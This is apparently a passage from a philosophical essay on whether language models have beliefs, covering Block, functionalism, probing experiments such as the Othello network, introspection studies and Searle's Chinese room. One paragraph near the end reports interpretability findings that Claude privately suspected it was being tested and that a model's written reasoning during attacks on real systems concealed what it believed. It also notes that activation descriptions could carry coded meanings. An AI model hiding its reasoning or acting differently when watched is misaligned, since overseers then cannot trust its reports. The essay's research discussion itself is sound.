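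Block also suggested that other machines could avoid the explosion and still not think, such as a computer that works out what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This example is less convincing than the lookup machine. A calculation that tracks every particle in a brain also tracks whatever happens there when a person thinks, and many philosophers would say it reproduces the thinking. Block admitted he had only sketched this part of his case.

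### What functionalists put inside

Functionalists can agree with Block that it matters how the behaviour is produced, because the lookup machine has nothing that plays the causal role of a belief. If a woman believes that her tap is dripping, that one belief helps to explain why she complains about the noise, buys a washer and puts a bowl in the sink. In the lookup machine, the replies to "What's that noise?" and "Why did you buy a washer?" are separate entries, so someone could change one without changing the other.

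Functionalists disagree about where the roles come from. The American philosopher David Lewis took them from everyday psychology. He proposed collecting the things that everyone knows about mental states and replacing the mental words with variables. A tiny part of the result might be:

There are states *x* and *y* such that seeing rain tends to cause *x*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause taking an umbrella.

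Here *x* is the belief that it is raining and *y* is the desire to stay dry. The full version would contain many more clauses. It would define all the states together, which is how functionalists avoid Chisholm's argument about Jones and his aunt.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, applies Lewis's view to language models and adds that a network could have beliefs even if the rest of its mind were unlike a human's. Finding out whether any states in a model have the roles Lewis describes requires experiments on its inner workings.

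Some agents make it easier to see how the roles might be filled. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each run by a language model and a file of notes in English. The software adds what a character observes to its file, and the model uses the most relevant notes to plan the character's day. One character's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character then went round the town, invited all the residents and asked them what they would like to do at the party. That one note influenced dozens of conversations, as a desire would.

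A chatbot without tools or notes fits everyday psychology less well, because so much of what people say about beliefs concerns seeing and doing things. Lewis required only that enough of these claims be true, so his theory gives no definite answer about such a chatbot until someone decides how many are enough.

Other functionalists take the roles from scientific psychology. On their view, the role of a memory might include how quickly people forget and what kinds of mistakes they make. Language models make some of the same mistakes. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) cite the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People often answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and early or small models often did the same. But a chatbot doesn't get tired, and it can repeat a long list exactly after reading it once. If belief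 requires a close match with human psychology, language models probably have no beliefs.

The third version, machine-state functionalism, comes from Putnam. In its simplest form, as Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, it identifies mental states with the total states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a table of rules. A drinks machine that charges two coins has a very short table:

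| Present state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A coin | Nothing | 2 |
| 2 | A coin | A drink | 1 |

Being in state 2 just means that one more coin will produce a drink and return the machine to state 1. Anything that follows this table has the same two states, whether it is made of cogs or chips.

This version of the theory doesn't distinguish a language model from a lookup machine that stores the same probabilities. The model's parameters are fixed, so the text so far determines the probability of each possible next piece of text. We can therefore treat each possible text as a state and write out a table, which the lookup machine would also follow. To tell the two apart, we would have to include the steps inside the network, and the theory doesn't specify how much detail to include.

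The view that a mental state is a total state of a Turing machine is also hard to apply to people. Someone can believe that it is raining and want a cup of tea, which are two mental states at once, but a Turing machine is in only one total state at a time. If a belief were a total state, a person and a language model could share a belief only if the rest of their machine tables matched too.

### Too liberal or too chauvinist

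Functionalists had accused behaviourists of attributing mental states to things that have none, a fault Block calls liberalism. He thought functionalism had the same fault. He imagined a robot with many people in place of a brain. Each person carries out the instruction in one square of a table that describes somebody's mind, so the robot has the same functional states as that person. Block doubted that the robot had a mind in addition to the minds of the people operating it.

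William Lycan, another American philosopher, replied that human brains look just as unpromising from close up. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing around, and it would seem absurd that their motion was an experience. Block accepted that Lycan's example changes people's intuitions, and he offered a version in which one person does all the work. He also said he thought some systems with people inside them would be intelligent. So it seems unwise to rely much on how strange such a system sounds.

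Taking the roles from scientific psychology would exclude more of these systems, but it leads to the opposite mistake, which Block calls chauvinism. Suppose we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed. If we then learned that their memories worked quite differently from ours, it would be unreasonable to conclude that they had never had a thought.

Functionalists have to find roles that are strict enough to exclude the army but loose enough to include the Martians. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar favours looser roles. He argues that a system with an input-output architecture like a human brain's can have a conscious, intelligent mind whatever its internal structure.

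The dilemma is most serious for consciousness, because it is hard to believe that an army of clerks feels pain. It is less serious for aboutness, because whether the clerks' ledgers contain a state about the rain does not depend on whether the army feels anything. For beliefs, a reasonable compromise is to require that one state contribute to many different responses, as the belief about the tap does. This requirement excludes the lookup machine and includes the Martians. Researchers would still have to find out whether a language model meets it.

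### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Many people who doubt that behaviour defines understanding still use it as evidence of understanding, but this also involves assumptions about how a system produces its answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short exam works for people. If a student thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, she will define it wrongly, and her haikus will be wrong in the same way. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a few questions are enough to test whether they understand one.

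They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function, *f*, that labels each relevant piece of text as correct (1) or incorrect (0). Let *f*\* be the right interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions, *S*, such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

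So a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. This inference doesn't hold for a machine whose interpretation is outside *F*ₕ. If the machine answers the keystone questions correctly but gets others wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues say it has potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. When asked to define each concept, the models were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would give 50%. (The researchers report this as 0.55 because they double the error rate so that 1 means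 guessing.) The models failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at producing examples, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL was the worst, with 62% wrong.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models gave consistent answers. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then had it judge in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. Across the nine models in this test, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and marked the answers. The marks differed from what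 they should have been about 31% of the time. The rate for o3-mini was 33%, so its consistency about examples did not make it reliable in general.

Some of these failures may have less to do with concepts than with how models receive text. Models get pieces of words rather than sounds, which makes rhyme unusually hard for them, but this doesn't explain the mistakes about game theory. A more general weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples to show that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy do sometimes miss it in a friend's story. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so these error rates are not reliable estimates for current models.

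The point about exams applies to newer models too. People come to give correct definitions in a way that makes a correct definition good evidence of understanding, but a machine may come to give them in some other way. Better tests can reveal that a machine relies on shallow rules, but they couldn't expose Block's lookup machine, which would never misapply a concept because its programmers would have stored the right answer to every question.

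### Debunking machine minds

People often use failures like these to argue that language models have no minds. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model fails a slightly changed version of a task, its earlier successes are weaker evidence of a general ability.

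Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but think that people apply it too quickly, because a system can have an ability and fail to show it. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they receive the word in chunks and not letter by letter. That is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Some failures also resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who sees his injured son says, "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died, and they seem to have matched the question to the familiar version. People make a similar mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark and say "two", although it was Noah who built the Ark, and we don't conclude that they can't reason.

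It is also unclear which failures matter. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a machine that never feels it has no beliefs. But if the discomfort only tends to accompany belief in humans, a machine could lack it and still have beliefs, and a test that required it would again face Block's problem of chauvinism.

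Some people argue that because a model only multiplies matrices, or was only trained to predict the next word, there is no need to suppose that it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument assumes, among other things, that the two explanations compete. Nerve cells explain why someone reaches for an umbrella, but most people don't conclude that the person's belief that it is raining played no part. Predicting text doesn't exclude reasoning either, since predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal" is a small exercise in logic.

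The argument also requires the mechanical explanation to be better. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention minds. But "it multiplies matrices" is true whatever the model outputs, so it doesn't help anyone predict the next output. If we suppose that a model can work out what people believe, we can predict that it will do well on new stories about people with false beliefs. This is an advantage, but such predictions may fail. For example, the models that could define strict dominance should have been able to recognise it, but they did not.

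Engineers train language models to predict words. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude that the models therefore do nothing else. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make a similar complaint about the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

Yet learning how a machine works can sometimes debunk the claim that it understands. We stop thinking that Block's machine understands once we know that it looks up each reply, because then nothing inside it connects one reply with another. Knowing that a model multiplies matrices doesn't settle whether its replies are connected, since matrices can be used to look things up, apply shallow rules or carry out a proof. A good debunking argument therefore has to specify what the multiplication accomplishes. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves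 find one such argument plausible. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, which seems to explain completely why models describe experiences too.

Their own view, which they call modest inflationism, is that people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them, although other evidence could outweigh it. They are more cautious about consciousness, which they think requires much more of a system. For belief, they suggest that an inner state with the right content and causal role could be enough. But this assumes that the state has content, so it can't explain what makes the state about one thing and not another.

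### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever go much further, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They think that if we accept the observation, we should accept the rest.

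They say they are not functionalists. They offer ChatGPT's behaviour as evidence that it has a mind, not as what having a mind consists in, so they can accept that Block's machine could exist without having a mind. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer. He could be innocent, but we knew that already, so pointing it out should not make us less confident.

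This is a good reply to Block's example, especially since nobody could build the machine. It is less good against the possibility that a language model relies on shallow rules, because that might actually be true. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio

P(fluent answers | mind) / P(fluent answers | no mind)

Before language models existed, the probability that a system without a mind would answer fluently was tiny, because nothing without a mind could hold a long conversation. Engineers have since trained systems on vast amounts of human conversation, and it is disputed how likely such a system would be to answer fluently without a mind. If it were just as likely to do so as a system with a mind, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the answers would be no evidence of a mind.

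Cappelen and Dever would reply that people are extremely good at detecting minds. They put our success rate well above 99%, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a thing. ELIZA fooled some people, but not for long, whereas people have now talked to language models for a very long time. But refrigerators are an easy case, and someone who can always tell banknotes from bus tickets may still be bad at spotting forgeries. Long experience with language models is better evidence, though it includes the odd failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found as well as the successes.

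Cappelen and Dever don't think such failures count for much. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody doubts that they have minds. This is right about occasional failures, but it is less persuasive if the failures suggest that a model didn't use the concept to produce its correct answers, since those answers were the evidence that it had a mind.

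### Must a thinker be rational?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. But they hold that thinkers are rational by nature, so ChatGPT does not think. Like Cappelen and Dever, they assume that mental abilities occur together, but they argue from the absence of one ability to the absence of the rest.

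The argument depends on how rational a thinker has to be. If thinkers must always respond correctly to their evidence, people don't think either, as the question about Moses shows. If responding correctly much of the time is enough, we have to test the first premise separately for each system, and a verdict on ChatGPT in 2024 may not hold for its successors. A coding agent that drops a failed repair is responding to evidence at least some of the time. The experiments comparing models with Bayes' rule gave mixed results, but they don't show that models ignore evidence altogether.

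In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) question the second premise's relevance in another way. They argue that language models might think purely by association, without being rational, and that if the models think at all, they probably think this way. People sometimes do too. The smell of bread may remind a man of his grandmother's kitchen. He has not inferred anything, and the smell is not evidence about the kitchen, but his thought is still about the kitchen. If a whole mind could consist of such thoughts, a machine could fail every test of rationality and still have states that are about something.

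## What has been found inside language models?

A shallow rule and a real grasp of a subject can produce the same correct answer, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Unlike the model's parameters, the activations change from one text to the next. An experimenter can record all of them, alter any of them, and run the model again from the same starting point. Nobody can do this with an animal or a person, but it is still hard to work out what, if anything, the activations are about.

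### What makes a state a representation?

Suppose a pattern of activations occurs whenever a text mentions rain. The pattern might represent rain, or it might be a by-product that does nothing. To show that it represents rain, researchers usually check that it varies with rain, that the model uses it to produce its output, and that changing it changes the output in a way that makes sense if the pattern is about rain.

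A car's fuel gauge shows why carrying information isn't enough. The needle varies with the petrol in the tank, but the engine doesn't use the needle. If someone pushes it to "empty" when the tank is full, the engine runs as before, while the driver starts looking for a petrol station. The needle represents the fuel level to the driver but not to the engine. In this case it also misleads the driver. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding counts a state as a representation only if it carries information, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses these requirements.

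This resembles Holt's method of removing things one at a time, but it is applied to part of the system. Holt would take away the hawk and see whether the hen stopped clucking. The new method changes something inside the hen instead. If an experimenter could switch on a state in her brain when there was no hawk, and she clucked to her chicks, that state would be a good candidate for a representation of a hawk. Holt's method can't find such a state because it treats the hen as a single unit. The new method doesn't replace his, though, since someone still has to show that hawks normally cause the state.

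### The Othello network

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small network, built like a language model, on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black.

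The network's vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move, since the four squares in the middle are full at the start. A computer generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, and the network learned to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

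It could not have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board by training probes. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. These probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The researchers trained them on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest. A linear probe can only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

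| Kind of probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would have been wrong about 47% of the time.

The comparison with the untrained network matters because a powerful probe could calculate the board itself, by recovering the list of moves from the activations and learning the rules of Othello. But the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, even though some information about the moves was there too, so training must have made the board easier to recover. This doesn't show whether the trained network used the information about the board or merely contained it.

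To find out, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there instead. The rule was

new *x* = *x* − *α* × ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *x* is the list of activations, *L* measures how far the probe's report is from the desired board, and *α* controls the size of the step. Engineers train networks with the same kind of rule, but here it changed the activations and left the parameters alone. Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at several layers, because the network would otherwise recalculate the original disc from earlier information.

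If the network was using the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues tested this in 1,000 positions, counting as errors any legal moves missing from the network's top predictions and any illegal moves among them. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, so no list of moves in the training data could have led to it. The average there fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

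This is strong evidence that the network had a state for each square and used it to choose moves. After an edit, the state was false of the game, and the network's predictions followed the false state. The states therefore meet both of Harding's further requirements. It is less clear what the states were about, since a computer generated the games and there was never a physical board. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, which allows some strings of moves and forbids others. The network may have learned much of this grammar without having anything like a model of physical objects.

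### Good predictions from a bad map

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with several other language models, some already trained on ordinary text, and found that they also learned to encode the board. Other researchers have questioned how the original network used its encoding of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 analysis suggesting that the network worked out its moves using thousands of narrow rules. One such rule might be that a particular move is legal if the next square has a white disc and the one beyond it a black disc. A person who understands Othello needs only one rule for the whole board. So a network can represent a position without representing the general principle that makes a move legal.

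*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tested whether a model that predicts well must have learned the world its data describes. The researchers turned taxi rides in New York into lists of turns and trained models to continue them. A model that had learned the street map from these lists should be able to find its way around the city, although nobody had shown it a map.

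Checking whether each predicted turn is legal is a weak test of this, because a program that always answered "straight on" would be right at many junctions. Vafa and colleagues therefore used the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the theory of formal languages, to design two stricter tests. The first takes two different routes that lead to the same junction, with taxis bound for the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. If it doesn't, it is treating one junction as two. The second takes routes that lead to different junctions and checks whether the model allows some continuation after one route but not the other. A model that fails this test is not distinguishing between the junctions.

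The models almost always made legal turns, but they did badly on these tests. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets that do not exist. The models' accuracy also fell when they had to take detours. Vafa later said that closing 1% of the streets cut it from nearly 100% to 67%.

These results show that good predictions, even together with a successful probe, are poor evidence that a model has learned the whole of the world that produced its data. An experimenter has to test the particular part in question. The models may still have represented some of that world, just as a commuter who gets lost when a street is closed still has beliefs about her usual route.

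### When is an inner state like a belief?

A state that represents a black disc on one square is much simpler than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. They think it makes sense to look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work well with language models. Economists, for example, offer people bets to find out what they believe, but a model can't receive winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone. That doubt looks too strong for newer models, because in Smolin and Wilder's experiments one number predicted most of a strong model's decisions.

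They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The first is accuracy. What the state marks as true should mostly be true, at least on matters where the model should be able to answer correctly, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. Similarly, someone interpreting a foreign language would start with statements about whether there are chairs in the room rather than statements about monetary policy.

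One group of researchers trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had been accurate because they detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, not truth itself.

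They also require coherence. If a model marks a sentence as true, it should mark its negation as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Experimenters can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities the model assigns to "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is not enough by itself, because properties other than truth are coherent too, such as being what most Westerners believe.

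Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against this, since the pattern for truth could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, because it lets researchers read a model's beliefs about subjects on which they have not trained the probe. This makes it a doubtful requirement for belief, since a model that represented truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs, even if they were hard to read.

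The last standard is use, which requires that the model's internal representation of what is true affect its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella when it rains. If an experimenter edits its activations so that it marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else, such as holding a newspaper overhead. This is harder to test than the Othello board because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. For example, a liar and an honest person can use the same true belief to say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a state that meets all four standards.

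### Planting a concept

A language model asked about its own states may only be imitating the way people describe theirs in the text it learned from. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which its researcher Jack Lindsey avoided this problem by planting something in the model for it to report.

Lindsey recorded the activations for a particular concept and subtracted what they had in common with other activations. This left a list of numbers that seemed to stand for the concept. He then told a model that he might inject a thought into it and asked whether it noticed anything, adding the numbers to its activations while it answered. In one example, the numbers came from text in capital letters, and the model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

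Adding such numbers often makes a model write about the concept, so a mention of shouting alone would prove little. But the model reported an injected thought *before* it had written anything about shouting, so it could not have got the idea by reading its own words. Even the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, usually failed. At the right injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. If the injection was too weak, it did not detect the concept, and if it was too strong, its answers became confused.

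In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, it was more likely to answer that it had meant the word and to make up a reason for it. The model's answer seems to have depended partly on a record of its earlier states, not only on the text.

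These results are evidence that some of a model's states carry information about its other states and affect what it reports about them. They do not show that the model is conscious of anything. A fairly simple mechanism might detect that some activity is unusual, while the planted concept determines which word the model reports. That would be a limited kind of self-monitoring, but much less than people usually mean by introspection.

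### Translating activity into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to translate a model's activations into English without relying on the model's reports about itself (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method uses two further copies of the model. One receives a list of activations and writes a description. The other receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards both copies when the reproduction is close to the original, so the description has to preserve as much information as possible.

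Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 completing a rhyming couplet. Before the model reached the end of the line, the description of its internal state already mentioned "rabbit", the word it was going to use for the rhyme. A state can therefore be about a word that the model has not yet written. Holt had trouble with this kind of case, in which the object is still in the future.

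The company also used the method to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. The descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, although Claude never wrote that it was suspicious. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations. If the descriptions are right, they could help with cases like Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real systems, in which its written reasoning didn't reliably show what it took its targets to be.

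But the descriptions may be wrong. Some include details that are not in the text, such as the phrase "wearing my white jacket". Mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to check than mistakes about the text. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they could convey information while using words in a private sense, just as two spies can communicate by using "rabbit" to mean a tank. The copy that writes the descriptions is also a version of Claude, so it might receive information about an odd situation and add its own conclusion that the situation is a test. For these reasons, Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and checks them by other methods.

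One alternative is the Jacobian lens, which uses a model's internal calculations to identify the concepts it represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### Without a complete account

Researchers once hoped to explain how every part of a network contributes to its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from this aim. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools that do this to help monitor its models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision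 for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *I Can See Everything* discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, that about 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and the estimate counts its positive and negative activity separately. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself tell us how billions of connections combine the neurons to produce an answer.

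Researchers can show that one state represents one thing without a complete account of the network, as the Othello experiment did. Completeness matters more for belief, because a belief, like the one about the dripping tap, has to contribute to many different responses. To show that a state does this, researchers have to trace its effects through much of the network, not just use it to change one answer.

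### Representations without clear goals

Goldstein and Levinstein compare this kind of evidence with the main philosophical theories of representation. They conclude that language models represent the world, because there is good evidence that the models meet a condition from each theory.

| What the theory requires of an inner state | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes recover the Othello board |
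| It causes behaviour | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| It takes part in familiar kinds of reasoning | GPT-4 judges whether something is a mop much as people do |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | Models arrange colours and places as they are related in reality |
| Some process selected it | Training keeps the settings that reduce errors |

The evidence about structure includes an experiment with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. Researchers showed it grids with a single 1 among many 0s, along with examples of how to describe the 1's position. After seeing examples for only north and east, it could describe positions to the south and west. It could also do this when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual answers were wrong, so it is unlikely to have been repeating something it had read.

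Some of the best evidence that a network can do more than memorise comes from one that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 plus 5 is 3. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. Much later it began to get the new ones right too, and researchers found that it was placing the numbers around a circle and adding them there.

The evidence for the third condition seems the weakest so far. GPT-4 made its judgements about mops in response to short stories, and people could disagree about what produced those judgements. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention failures. Some models that had learned that *A* is *B* could not tell that *B* is *A*, and models of GPT-4o's generation failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that all these conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some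 of them a little.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have beliefs and desires, because these require both representations and stable dispositions to act. A model may behave very differently if someone rewords a question, and they consider this potentially the most serious problem. One answer is to treat each conversation as a separate agent, as Goldstein and Lederman do. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always write what it believes.

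Coding agents strengthen the case, since they make plans and revise them over many steps. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users supply the agents' goals, that each session usually starts afresh, and that training may have left a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a settled set of desires. The first point is not very persuasive, because a builder who gets the plans from a client still wants the wall to be straight. A patchwork would be a bigger problem, because no single set of goals would then explain what the agent did. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is open.

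### Who chooses the label?

A probe can only output the labels an experimenter has trained it to output. Li and colleagues labelled each disc black or white, and their linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then recovered the board very well from the same network. The new labels make sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a network that uses them does not need separate rules for Black and White.

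Nonlinear probes with the old labels had also worked, and so had edits based on them. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the experimenter chose the right label. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives another example, a pattern that researchers took to mean "God" but that might occur with any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even with text unrelated to religion. Labels written by a language model, as in Anthropic's method, might also be wrong.

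Like the frog's snap, a pattern of activations could represent any of several properties that usually occur together. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe for truth must be trained on settled facts, which are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. An experimenter can separate some of these properties by finding cases where they differ, such as a popular belief that is false. If the pattern follows popular belief in those cases, it was wrong to label it "true".

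Other pairs of labels apply to exactly the same boards. "This disc belongs to the player about to move" is true when and only when the disc is black and it is Black's turn, or white and it is White's. No board fits only one of these descriptions, so researchers cannot use such a board to choose between them with a probe or an edit. They can still prefer the first description because it is simpler given how the rest of the network uses the state, or because of what training selected the state to do, but both reasons go beyond what the state varies with.

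## Is a machine's meaning only borrowed from the people who made it?

When researchers find a pattern inside a network, someone has to decide whether to label it "black disc" or "opponent's disc". In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that whatever intentionality computers seem to have depends on people in the same way, and is "solely in the minds" of those who program and use them. If he is right, a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the symbols on a map, however well the computer performs.

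### The Chinese room

Searle was attacking "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, as people do. His example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger will infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants.

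Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. With good enough rules, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and both sets of answers look equally good from outside, even though he understands only the English stories.

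The argument can be set out like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any program by following its rules, and still understand no Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. Human brains do produce understanding.
5. So brains do not produce understanding just by running a program, and a machine that understood would need whatever causal powers brains use to produce it.

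Searle does not conclude that machines can't think. He says that brains are machines, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too.

Block's lookup machine had a bad program, so a functionalist could ask for a better one. Searle's argument is more ambitious, because he could follow the better program's rules too. In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), he still called the Chinese room a "knockout blow" to strong AI.

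Searle also compared understanding with rain. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, so he saw no reason to think a simulation of understanding would understand anything. The computer scientist Robert Wilensky replied that a simulation can keep some properties of the original and lose others. A simulated calculation, for example, still gets the sum right. The comparison supports Searle only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic, which is what the two sides disagree about.

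### The man and the system

The most common reply to Searle is an objection to the second premise. On this "systems reply", the man is only one part of the system that runs the program. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and it is the system as a whole that understands Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He would still understand no Chinese, and Searle concludes that nothing inside him would either.

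That last step does not follow. A computer can run a program that imitates another computer, and the imitated computer can crash while the real one keeps working. Everyone agrees that the man understands no Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) argued that the process in the man's head does understand it, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Wilensky pointed out that if we ask in written Chinese whether anyone here understands Chinese, the answer is "of course", but if we ask the man in English, he says no.

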